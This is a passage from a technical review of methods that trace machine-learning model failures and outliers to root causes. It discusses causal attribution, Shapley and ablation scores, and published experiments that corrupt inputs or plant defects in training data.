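If both noise terms in the chain are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only high values of $x_2$ count as extreme, the probability of a value of 10 or more is about $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$. A value of 10 therefore has an outlier score of 12.46.

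| Randomized noise terms | $P(x_2 \ge 10)$ when $N_1 = 5$ | $P(x_2 \ge 10)$ when $N_2 = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| $N_1$ only | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.5 |
| $N_2$ only | 0.5 | $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$ |
| Both | $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |

When the disturbance was in $N_1$, the contributions are 13.42 for $N_1$ and −0.96 for $N_2$. When it was in $N_2$, they are 32.50 for $N_2$ and −20.04 for $N_1$. The disturbed noise term ranks first both times, but the sizes are hard to interpret. The −20.04 is negative because $x_2$ is much less likely to reach 10 when $N_1$ is fixed at 0 than when it varies freely. Such small probabilities are also hard to estimate. In their simulations, Budhathoki and colleagues draw samples and count the extreme ones, but no feasible number of samples would include an event with a probability of $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$.

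Working with probabilities helps when several conditions must coincide. Suppose an alarm sounds only if a coin lands heads and a one-in-a-thousand valve failure occurs. The ordinary Shapley value of the alarm, with a baseline in which neither occurs, gives each condition one half. The method of Budhathoki and colleagues instead gives each independent condition minus the logarithm of its probability, which is 0.7 for the coin and 6.9 for the valve, an answer an engineer would surely prefer.

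*On Root Cause Localization and Anomaly Mitigation through Causal Inference* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses recovered noise terms more directly. In its example, a declined loan applicant has low savings because of low income. The savings are no lower than expected at that income, so the noise term for savings is unremarkable and only income counts as a root cause. In practice, Han and colleagues flag a feature if its noise term falls in the lowest or highest 12.5% of the normal distribution. This threshold is loose, because an undisturbed feature's noise term falls in those tails a quarter of the time. In a table with 20 undisturbed features, about five would be wrongly flagged.

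To test their method, Budhathoki and colleagues generated 1,000 random causal graphs with linear functions and at least ten variables upstream of the target. They planted one to five faults per case by setting noise terms between 3 and 5 standard deviations above their means. They scored the method's rankings of causes with NDCG, which has a maximum of 1 and gives more credit for putting the largest causes near the top. On average, the method beat a ranking by z-score (a variable's distance from its mean in standard deviations) for every list length from one to ten. When they deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the arrows before fitting the functions, the method's scores fell but were still no worse than those of the z-score ranking.

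This test was favourable to the method because the planted faults were exactly the kind it looks for and the fitted functions had the right form. The test also covered only one kind of error in the graph, deleted arrows. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that there would be no reason to expect sensible results if the functions were badly wrong.

They also applied the method to a river gauge in England, just below where three rivers meet. It attributed four extreme flows in March 2019 almost entirely to high flows at the stations upstream. They report that this agrees with intuition and the raw data, but it was to be expected because they modelled the downstream flow as the sum of the upstream flows plus a remainder.

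### What causal methods need to know

The method relies heavily on the graph, and one wrong arrow can bring back the original problem. If someone draws the chain's arrow backwards, from $x_2$ to $x_1$, then $x_2$ has no upstream variables and receives the whole score of 12.46, whichever noise term was disturbed.

The functions must also be invertible, meaning that the observed values determine the noise terms. For example, if the instrument for $x_2$ can't show more than 10, a reading of 10 with $x_1 = 0$ is consistent with any $N_2$ of 10 or more. The root cause must be one of the variables or at least act through one of them. Budhathoki and colleagues tell users to add any other variables that might explain the outlier. Hidden common causes, such as rain that falls on all three rivers, don't invalidate the method if the functions are known, but they bias functions estimated from data.

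*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) lists three practical problems with the approach: it needs both the graph and the functions, it uses regression models in regions with hardly any data, and it relies on Shapley values. Later methods address one or more of these problems.

The chain shows the problem with regression. Suppose a disturbance sets $x_1$ to 10, so that $x_2$ reaches 20. The engineer predicts $x_2$ from $x_1$ with a decision tree trained on normal data, in which $x_1$ rarely exceeds 3. A tree can't extrapolate, so it predicts about 6. The recovered $N_2$ is therefore 14, when the true value is 0. If the engineer uses this value to estimate what $x_2$ would have been with $x_1$ at its usual value of 0, the result is about 14, still more than six standard deviations from normal, so the true root cause appears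 not to matter.

*Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions* (Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method, IDI, that doesn't recover the noise. IDI requires that a root cause be anomalous while its parents are normal, and that resetting it to a usual value return the target to normal. To check the second condition, IDI resets the candidate, draws new noise for everything downstream and calculates the target. In the example, this means running the tree at $x_1 = 0$, where it has plenty of data, and adding a typical $N_2$. The result is normal, so $x_1$ counts as the root cause.

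IDI's drawback is that it ignores the noise that actually occurred. For chains with additive noise, Nagalapatti and colleagues prove that the error of IDI's estimate is bounded by a sum that includes the standard deviation of the noise. The corresponding bound for the counterfactual method includes the distance between the normal and the anomalous distributions, which is large for any real outlier. IDI is therefore the better choice when the noise is small and the fitted functions extrapolate badly, but it may well be worse when the functions are accurate and the noise is large.

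For systems with several faults, Nagalapatti and colleagues assume that any path to the target contains at most one root cause. If $N_1 = 5$ and $N_2 = 10$ in the chain, the first condition removes $x_2$ from the list because its parent is anomalous, so IDI misses one of the two root causes.

Choosing an anomalous variable with normal parents as the root cause would also make a useful baseline. It needs the graph but no Shapley values or counterfactuals. Comparing a causal method only with plain z-scores can't show whether an improvement came from the method's calculations or just from the graph.

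Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers*, replace the Shapley calculation with a form of integrated gradients. Their method, SIREN, measures extremeness by the negative logarithm of the target's probability density rather than by a tail probability. They train a network to estimate how the log density changes with each noise term. Statisticians call this gradient the score function, which is different from an anomaly score. They then add up the gradients along a path between normal noise values and those of the outlier, and average over several normal reference points.

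The calculation for the chain is simple with a straight path from zero noise and without the scaling factor that Nguyen and colleagues use. The negative log density of $x_2$ rises by $x_2^2/10$, which is 10 when $x_2 = 10$. The method attributes all 10 to $N_1$ if only $N_1$ moved, and to $N_2$ if only $N_2$ moved, with no negative contributions. SIREN also handles nonlinear functions and noise whose size depends on the parents, and it doesn't need the training data to explain an outlier. But Nguyen and colleagues call their motivation for linking the integral to tail probabilities "non-rigorous", and they still assume a known graph, independent noise terms and no hidden common causes.

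A fault may also lie in the link between two variables. Suppose the factor of 2 in the chain jumps to 4 while $x_1$ is 2.5. Then $x_2$ reaches 10 and the recovered $N_2$ is 5, so the problem appears to be at $x_2$ itself. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) includes links, the arrows of the graph, as possible causes alongside the variables.

In *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, Schkoda and Janzing (2026) do not need a known graph. They assume linear relationships, allow feedback loops, and require a strong disturbance that spreads in the same way as normal variation. They can then identify a shortlist of the true root causes and any parents that share a loop with them. Top-1 accuracy would be an unfair measure for this method because the theory doesn't determine which entry on the shortlist is the cause.

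### When the largest deviation is the cause

Ranking by z-score would have worked for both disturbances in the chain. If each noise term has a standard deviation of 1, $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 2.24, so a disturbance of $N_1 = 5$ puts $x_1$ 5 standard deviations from its mean and $x_2$ only 4.5.

The order easily reverses, though. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, consider $Y = X + N$, where $X$ and $N$ are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. Someone sets $X$ to 2, and $N$ happens to be 1. Then $Y$ is 3, which is 2.12 standard deviations from its mean, while $X$ is only 2 from its own, so the symptom ranks above the cause. Yet $Y$ is not unusual given $X$, since a noise value of 1 or more occurs about 16% of the time.

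Janzing and colleagues also show that such reversals are usually small, provided one measures deviation by the tail-probability score $S$. For any $\Delta \ge 0$,

$$P\{S(Y) \ge c + \Delta \mid S(X) \ge c\} \le e^{-\Delta}.$$

The bound holds because the probability that both $S(X) \ge c$ and $S(Y) \ge c + \Delta$ can't exceed the probability that $S(Y) \ge c + \Delta$, which is at most $e^{-(c+\Delta)}$. Dividing by $P\{S(X) \ge c\} = e^{-c}$ gives $e^{-\Delta}$. Given an outlier in $X$, the chance that $Y$ scores at least 3 above the threshold $c$ is at most 5%. In the example, the scores are 3.09 for $X$ and 3.38 for $Y$ when deviations in both directions are counted, so the reversal is slight.

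Z-scores do not provide this protection. If $Y = X^3$ and $X$ is 4 standard deviations from its mean, $Y$ is about 16.5 standard deviations from its mean, even though the two events have the same probability.

In the conference version of the paper on missing structural knowledge, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to polytrees, networks in which at most one path connects any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. They prove that anomalies with small scores are unlikely to cause anomalies with larger ones. This gives some theoretical support to simple rankings by deviation, including raw-error ranking, as long as one first converts the deviations to tail probabilities. Comparing an attribution method with uncalibrated errors may therefore understate how well the baseline can perform.

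The support is limited. The inequality also holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged, so it can't show which is the cause. It describes outliers that occur at their natural frequencies, and an attacker has no reason to keep to those. If one fault has 50 downstream symptoms, some may well be slightly more anomalous than the fault itself.

### Changes in a distribution or in accuracy

An outlier is a single observation, but someone whose model has been getting worse for a month has thousands of observations, and each may look perfectly ordinary. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, describe a causal method for this situation. For a given graph, the joint distribution of the variables is a product of mechanisms, one for each variable given its parents:

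$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_m) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j).$$

The method estimates every mechanism for both the old and new periods, then swaps the old mechanisms for the new ones one at a time and records how the target's mean changes after each swap. A mechanism's Shapley value is the average change from swapping it, taken over all orders. The same procedure can explain a loss of accuracy if the graph includes a variable that is 1 when the model's prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong, since the mean of that variable is the accuracy. In the earlier XOR example, the method would attribute the whole loss to the distribution of $x_2$, though it would again require some correct answers for the new data.

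Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 90% of young patients and 70% of old ones. Last year 80% of the clinic's patients were young, so the model's accuracy was 86%. This year only half are young, and a new thermometer has cut the model's accuracy on old patients to 50%, so overall accuracy is 70%. If the patient mix changes first, accuracy falls by 6 points, then by another 10 when the thermometer changes. If the thermometer changes first, accuracy falls by 4 points, then by another 12 when the mix changes. The Shapley values average each change's effect over the two orders, which gives 9 points for the mix and 7 for the thermometer.

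Zhou and colleagues object to this averaging when the graph allows only one causal order, because Shapley values then include orders that can't occur. Here, a patient's age comes before their temperature reading. Counting only the order with the mix first gives 6 points to the mix and 10 to the thermometer, which reverses the ranking. A test would therefore need to specify the order before anyone could say which method identified the main cause.

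Neither division is quite right for someone deciding what to repair. Replacing the thermometer now would recover 10 points, and restoring the old mix of patients would recover 12. Of the two, the clinic can only replace the thermometer, because it can't make its patients younger.

Zhou and colleagues mention several other weaknesses. With 34 variables and a year of daily data, a single estimate can take minutes and confidence intervals more than ten minutes. Thirty days of data often give unstable results. In their simulations, the causal method ranked the root causes correctly when given the correct graph, but got the sizes of their contributions wrong. It failed when the graph was wrong. They also applied it to revenue changes for two vendors on a shopping site, alongside a simple accounting breakdown. For one vendor, the two methods swapped the contributions of page views and conversion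 rate (the share of views that lead to a purchase). Nobody knew the true cause, so the comparison couldn't show which method was right, and they turned to simulations for this reason. They propose a method that adds causal links to the accounting breakdown and keeps most of its speed.

Accounting without a causal graph can still find something easy to miss. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, give the example of a service with two data centres. The success rate rises from 80% to 90% at one centre and from 50% to 55% at the other, yet the overall rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7%, because requests to the weaker centre increased from 20 to 100 while the stronger one still received 50. At the old success rates, the new mix of requests would have lowered the overall rate to 60%, and the improvements at the two centres raised it to 66.7%. The calculation locates the fall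 in the mix of requests. It doesn't show why so many more requests went to the weaker centre, which may be where the fault lies.

### Questions that an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions are also limited in what they can show about the model itself, not only about causes outside it. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity, in their sense, means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

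They also assume a rich class of possible models that includes piecewise linear functions, which moderately sized neural networks can represent. The baseline must also include values some distance from the input.

Imagine someone who sees only an attribution and has to decide whether the model's output rises or falls as a particular feature increases slightly. Let $p$ be the lowest probability that this person is right over all rising models, and $q$ the lowest over all falling ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

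$$p + q \le 1.$$

Flipping a coin gives $p = q = 0.5$, so no rule for reading attributions guarantees anything better than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature's value is 1, its baseline is 0, and we want to know how the model behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. By completeness, both attributions equal $f(1) - f(0) = 1$, although one model is rising near the input and the other is falling. A third model could dip from 0 at $x = 0$ to −0.1 at $x = 0.9$ and climb back through 0 at $x = 1$, so its attribution would be zero even though its output is sensitive to the feature.

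The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any desired attribution, one can change the model farther from the input to produce that attribution. Linearity extends this to models with many features, because one can build the model as a sum and change each part separately.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on their measure of survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

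A worst-case theorem may matter little in practice if the models it relies on never occur, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the model's slope there for more than a quarter of these models. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and found the correct answers by changing one feature at a time in small steps. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

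Correlated features cause problems for feature attributions even without a rich class of models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) includes an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also has a positive result for attributions that score groups of features together.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't rule out useful localization tests. In the one-feature example, an attribution of 1 correctly measures how much the output rose as the feature went from 0 to 1. Someone who asks which reading raised an anomaly score from normal to alarming wants the same kind of information. The theorem applies if that person then infers that slightly adjusting the reading would lower the score. It also concerns conclusions drawn from a single input's attribution, so it doesn't directly cover comparing attributions before and during a fault, as Vishnampet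 and colleagues do.

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs. Suppose its output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, and one wants to detect an output change of $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. They construct a test with $n$ random evaluations that never raises a false alarm and detects the change with a probability of at least

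$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations are enough for a detection rate of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, an estimated 20,000 or so are needed for a detection rate above 90%.

However, no number of evaluations of $f$ would distinguish the two disturbances in the chain, because with $x_2$ held at 10, changing $x_1$ has no effect on $f$, whether the fault was in $N_1$ or $N_2$. Learning that $x_1$ drives $x_2$ requires studying the system itself, for example by deliberately changing $x_1$ and observing $x_2$.

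## Experiments that corrupt the inputs of a working model

Machine-learning models are easy to experiment on. Experimenters can copy the data, corrupt one column, run the same model on both versions and check whether an attribution method identifies the corrupted column. Three experiments published between 2019 and 2024 work roughly this way, using advertising models, a hospital's records and a database server. In each, the model was sound and only its inputs changed.

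### Advertising models at Meta

Vishnampet and colleagues published the Meta experiment in March 2024. The models predict whether a user will engage with an item, and they keep training on new data, so a corrupted feature can do lasting damage. If the feature inflates the prediction for an advertisement, the system shows it more often, users ignore it, and those displays become training data for the next version. Engineers start looking for a cause when the ratio of predicted to observed events moves well away from 1.

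Vishnampet and colleagues run examples from the anomaly and from a control period before it through one version of the model that has trained on neither. They use feature ablation with fixed baseline values, and score feature $j$ on example $i$ as

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{\tilde p_{ij}}{p_i} & \text{if } p_i \text{ is above a fixed threshold,} \\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1-\tilde p_{ij}}{1-p_i} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

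where $p_i$ is the model's prediction and $\tilde p_{ij}$ is its prediction with feature $j$ at the baseline.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If resetting a feature halves a prediction from 0.8 to 0.4, the score is log 0.5, or −0.69. If resetting it doubles a prediction from 0.1 to 0.2, the score is log(0.8/0.9), or −0.12. The standard ablation score in the Captum library, $1 - \tilde p/p$, would be 0.5 for the first change and −1 for the second, so the second would look twice as large.

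The log ratio equals the change in cross-entropy, the loss that engineers typically use to train such models, with the sign reversed and the model's own thresholded prediction treated as the true answer. Engineers can therefore compute the score before they know the real outcomes. But the score can't show whether a feature makes the predictions worse, because it counts those predictions as correct.

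Each feature's global importance in a period is

$$I_j = c_j \cdot \operatorname{median}\{|w_{ij}| : w_{ij} \neq 0\},$$

where the coverage $c_j$ is the share of examples with a non-zero score. A feature with a coverage of 40% and a median score of 0.05 has an importance of 0.02. A plain median over all examples would be 0 for this feature, and would still be 0 if a broken pipeline wiped out half of its values. With coverage in the formula, the importance falls to 0.01.

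Finally, Vishnampet and colleagues rank the features by the absolute difference in $I_j$ between the two periods and give the top 30 to an engineer. Because the ranking ignores relative changes, a feature whose $I_j$ rises tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, ranks below one whose $I_j$ rises from 0.100 to 0.102.

They tried the method on 11 cases. Three changed a feature's values, by doubling a number, cubing a number, or setting a category to one constant. Four replaced three or four features with their baselines in all or half of the examples. Three damaged lists of IDs by removing half the entries or setting all the weights to zero. The last recreated a real incident with encoded features. For comparison, they also tried their ranking by change in correlation, which takes less computation.

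| Type of corruption | Cases | Corrupted features | In the top 30, ablation | In the top 30, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed values | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Replaced with baseline | 4 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Damaged ID lists | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted encoding | 1 | 2 | 2 | Not available |
| Total | 11 | 22 | 15 | 7 of 20 |

Ablation therefore had a recall of 68% (15/22), against 35% (7/20) for correlation. On the ten cases with results for both methods, ablation found 13 of the 20 features, or 65%. It did better than correlation in seven of those cases, worse in one, and the same in two. At-least-one recall was 100% for ablation and 50% for correlation. Average recall by chance is about 3%, so ablation's recall was clearly not due to chance.

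The 68% is still a rough estimate. The Wilson interval for a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ independent trials is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 15/22$, $n = 22$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 47% to 84%. Even this is too narrow, because features corrupted together aren't independent trials: they pass through the model at the same time and compete for the same 30 places. If the 22 features carried only as much information as 11 independent ones, the interval would be 39% to 88%. The same results also give a recall of 82% instead of 68% if recall is calculated for each case and then averaged over the 11 cases.

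All seven misses occurred in cases where features were replaced with their baselines, and the formula helps to explain why. If a feature sits at its baseline in every example, resetting it changes nothing, so its importance drops to zero. The shift therefore equals the feature's previous importance, which is small for an unimportant feature. An important feature that breaks at the same time changes the model's predictions, which shifts the ablation scores of healthy features. Those shifts can push the unimportant feature out of the top 30. Vishnampet and colleagues report that the method misses unimportant features when they fail along with important ones.

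Completely removing a feature from the less important half of the list changed predictions by 0.12% on average and 1% at most. This is a good defence if the aim is to restore the predictions, but an engineer who wants to find every broken pipeline needs another method as well.

Corruption that makes values extreme has no such limit. In the eleventh case, an upstream model supplies vectors of 1,024 numbers, with four numbers packed into each integer. Dividing the integers by 10 scrambled the bits of the packed numbers instead of dividing each number by 10, and the magnitude of the decoded vectors grew by a factor of 30,000. The importance of the two features rose from very low values, 0.0029 and 0.0082, to 0.6282 and 1.1794, making them the two highest-ranked.

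The first ten cases all corrupt the same data and use the uncorrupted version as the control, so anything odd about that sample affects all ten results. This design also makes the test easier than a real incident, because the two sets differ only in the planted fault. In practice the control comes from the same hour on the previous day, and healthy features will have changed since then. When Vishnampet and colleagues ran the comparison continuously in production, its alerts had low precision.

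### Comparing the data without the model

The correlation ranking was also a weak baseline. In four of the cases, the corrupted features (or, for one ID list, its weights) have the same value in every example. A check for columns that suddenly became constant would have found all nine corrupted features in those cases, if no healthy column was constant too. Ablation found six of them. Vishnampet and colleagues show engineers each feature's change in coverage, but they don't test it as a separate ranking.

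A year later, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) published a much larger test of methods that only compare data, in *Feature Shift Localization Network*. They split each of 12 datasets into two halves and corrupted 5%, 10% or 25% of the features in one half. With up to ten types of corruption, this produced 342 corrupted datasets. Their neural network, FSL-Net, uses statistical summaries of both halves to estimate the probability that each feature is corrupt. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged features that are corrupt).

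FSL-Net had an average F1 of 0.894. Applying a threshold directly to simple statistics for each column, such as means and histograms, gave only 0.307. Some corruptions preserve every column's distribution and break only the relationships between columns, and methods that test one column at a time failed completely on those. So a check for constant columns would have done well in Meta's test partly because of the faults it used.

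An older method, DataFix, did about as well as FSL-Net but took 36 times as long on average. It trains a random forest to separate the old data from the new, removes the features with the highest importance scores, and repeats until the forest can hardly separate the two. DataFix therefore uses feature importance to find corrupted inputs, but the scores describe the forest rather than the model in use. In the earlier XOR example, the working model ignored $x_2$, but a forest trained to separate the two periods would rely on $x_2$ because nothing else separates them.

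Barrabés and colleagues assume that uncorrupted new data would match the old data. This is true of two random halves of a dataset, but not of advertising traffic from consecutive days. Their method also can't identify which of the changed features affect the model's predictions.

### Attributing the loss in a hospital

Another way to find which inputs are doing harm is to attribute the model's errors to its inputs. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues did this for a model that uses 2,185 features to predict how long a hospital procedure will take. The journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, followed in January 2020.

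When a procedure's duration is known, $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula can be the model's loss instead of its output. The Shapley values then add up to the loss on the real input minus the loss at the baseline. A feature's value is negative if it made the prediction more accurate and positive if it made the prediction less accurate.

Suppose a model's baseline prediction is 100 minutes. Knowing that a procedure is in room 6 raises the prediction by 30 minutes, and knowing that it is in room 13 lowers it by 20. A procedure in room 6 actually takes 130 minutes. With the correct room label, the model predicts 130 minutes and the squared error falls from 900 at the baseline to 0, so the room's attribution is −900. If a bug swaps the two room labels, the model predicts 80 minutes and the squared error rises from 900 to 2,500, so the room's attribution is +1,600.

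Attributions of the prediction would reveal much less here. The swap changes the room's contribution from +30 to −20 for this procedure, and from −20 to +30 for a procedure in room 13. If the two rooms are equally busy, the average contribution and the number of procedures recorded in each room stay the same, so a ranking based on shifts in importance, like Meta's, could miss the swap entirely.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues deliberately introduced this fault by swapping the labels of rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap was visible in the curve of the loss attributed to room 6, but not in the curve of the model's overall loss. Overall loss can easily hide such a fault. For example, if the two rooms host 4% of all procedures and the swap raises the average loss there by a quarter, overall loss rises by about 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

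The plots also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. The loss attributed to the type of anaesthesia spiked for a while, and the researchers traced this to a configuration problem that had broken that field in the hospital's electronic records. In some ways this is better evidence than the swap, because nobody chose the fault to suit the method, and one can confirm a configuration problem without using Shapley values. Another plot showed the feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, drifting from helping the model to hurting it. Retraining might help with that kind of drift, but repairing a field would not.

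However, these results are not a full localization test. The plots show only selected features, and there is no ranking of all 2,185, so top-k accuracy can't be calculated. Someone who didn't know where to look would need a rule for picking out suspicious curves, and a rule that wrongly flagged 1% of healthy features would produce about 22 false alarms. Finally, the real fault was discovered using the method itself, so the number of other faults it missed is unknown.

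Loss attribution also needs the correct answers, which a hospital has as soon as an operation ends but a lender may not have for months. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) proposes XPE, a method meant to work without them. XPE pairs each new example with the old one it most resembles, using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. It assumes that both examples in a pair have the same correct answer, then computes Shapley values for the estimated loss as the features move from their old values to their new ones.

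To test XPE, researchers corrupted images to imitate problems such as a dirty lens or stray light, then measured whether restoring the high-scoring pixels also restored the model's performance. Across four image datasets and eight types of corruption, the correlation between XPE's scores and the recovery ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. The researchers also tested a simple difference between the attributions of the old and new examples, which resembles Meta's approach. Its correlation never exceeded 0.32 and was usually close to zero.

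The methods did worse on tabular data. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average. The correlation between XPE's score for that column and the actual change in loss was above 0.12 for only one of eight combinations of dataset and model. The correlation for the simple difference ranged from −0.13 to 0.10.

Meta's results can still hold despite the low correlations. The correlation is high if the corrupted column's score is largest for the examples on which the loss rose most, so a method could rank that column first every time and still have a low correlation. But the low figures are a good reason not to treat the size of an attribution shift as a measure of harm.

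### Comparing a slow database job with a normal one

Sometimes a more specific comparison than yesterday's average is available, such as an earlier run of the same job that took the normal time. Griffon, a Microsoft system for explaining slow cloud computing jobs, subtracts one run's attributions from the other's and ranks the features by the difference. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with two attribution methods, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP for tree models.

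TreeInterpreter follows an example down a decision tree and credits the change in the predicted value at each split to the feature used there. Suppose the average at the root is 10. A split on the type of index leads to a node with an average of 6, and a split on memory then leads to a leaf with an average of 5. The type of index gets −4 and memory gets −1. Unlike SHAP, TreeInterpreter considers the features only in the order in which they occur in the tree. It also doesn't guarantee consistency, as SHAP does. Consistency means that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature has more effect.

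The data came from running Stack Overflow queries repeatedly on a PostgreSQL database under different settings for memory, indexing and disk access. Sharma and colleagues trained a random forest of 200 trees to predict the logarithm of the run time. In one test, they took pairs of recorded jobs that differed in only one of the three settings. In the other, they changed a setting in the data by hand without rerunning the query. An attribution counted as correct if the changed setting had the largest difference.

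| How the setting changed | Top-1, SHAP | Top-1, TreeInterpreter | Top-3, SHAP | Top-3, TreeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between recorded jobs | 64% | 76% | 88% | 96% |
| By hand | 61% | 82% | 86% | 97% |

TreeInterpreter was also about 60 times faster, taking 0.058 seconds per job compared with 3.44 for SHAP. SHAP's main weakness was that it tended to attribute problems to the index. When the researchers changed the memory setting by hand, SHAP ranked that setting first in 46% of cases and TreeInterpreter did so in 83%.

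SHAP's consistency compares one feature's scores in two models, so it doesn't help much with this test, which compares several features' scores for two inputs to one model. Correct Shapley values can then rank the wrong feature first. Suppose a change in the memory setting lowers the output by 1 with the index at its baseline, but raises it by 3 with the job's actual index. The Shapley value of memory averages the two effects, so it rises by (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. The output rises by 3 in total, so the index gets the other 2, even though only the memory setting changed. Such interactions may cause some of SHAP's errors, though Sharma and colleagues don't test this.

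The test set has about 14,000 jobs, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the methods. But the jobs all come from one database, and only three settings varied. Sharma and colleagues also included every pair of jobs that differed in one setting, however small the difference in run time, so some pairs may have had hardly any slowdown to explain.

They did not test either method against the obvious alternative of comparing the two jobs' settings, which would find the cause every time because only one setting differs. An attribution becomes useful when many things differ between two runs and most of them are harmless, but this experiment included no such cases.

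### Choosing the faults

Planted faults are good evidence on a narrow question because, when two datasets differ only in one corrupted column, any change in the attributions must come from that corruption. Meta's cases show that a fairly crude attribution method can find such a column among about 1,000 if the model uses it.

How well ablation works in practice depends on which faults occur. In Meta's test, it found half of the features that the researchers replaced with baselines and all eight of the other corrupted features. If those rates held elsewhere, a company where 90% of corrupted features have missing values could expect a recall of 55%, and one where only 10% do could expect 95%. Vishnampet and colleagues based their types of corruption on their own experience, which makes the faults realistic, but they don't report how often each type occurs.

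Experimenters also choose how large the faults are. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a procedure that shifts the test data by five standard deviations, then uses Shapley values to find which features make a model uncertain. A plain z-score would detect a shift that large. By contrast, three of Meta's cases changed the average prediction by less than 0.25%, which probably would not have set off an alarm. Barrabés and colleagues reduce one source of bias by training FSL-Net on some types of corruption and testing it on others, though they still chose both sets.

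Real faults also occur while other things are changing. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that earlier methods for tracing changes in performance to features don't explicitly separate a fault in the data pipeline from a change in the population, although both can alter the same feature. It therefore tests the two together. It adds that records of where each feature came from can lead an engineer to the faulty component, but don't show how the fault affected the model. Another recent method, *ShapShift* (2026), explains changes in a model's predictions by subgroup and is meant to measure how much of the change its explanation covers. An engineer could use that figure as a warning that the cause lies elsewhere.

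Of the faults in the Meta, hospital and database experiments, only the corrupted encoding and the broken anaesthesia field began as real incidents. A fairer sample would come from a company's incident log, with the cases chosen before anyone runs the method.

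## Experiments that plant defects in the model or its training data

An engineer who finds a corrupted column can repair it without changing the model. A fault in what the model has learned is harder to find, because every input may be correct. For example, an X-ray classifier may have learned to recognize a hospital's printed tag instead of a disease. An attribution could provide a clue to the problem, as with the patient identification number in Ribeiro and colleagues' example.

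Most experiments on defects in a network or its training data use images. Researchers plant a defect, use an attribution method to score every pixel, and draw the scores as a heatmap. They then check whether the heatmaps show the defect.

### Four kinds of bug

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four bugs: two in the training data, one in the network's weights, and one in the inputs given to the trained network. They tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients.

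The researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs on photographs in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. This created a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. The network then classified pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared each method's heatmaps with masks that assigned all the importance to the background and none to the animal. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Random noise scored almost zero.

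They also tried a more lenient mask, which weights the background by the attribution for a picture of the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 with this mask. VarGrad scored highest, though it scored only 0.075 with the strict mask. The lenient mask is partly circular because it gives a high score to a method that attributes the background the same way with and without the animal, whether or not that attribution is correct. The strict-mask results support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that attributions can diagnose this bug, but only for most of the methods.

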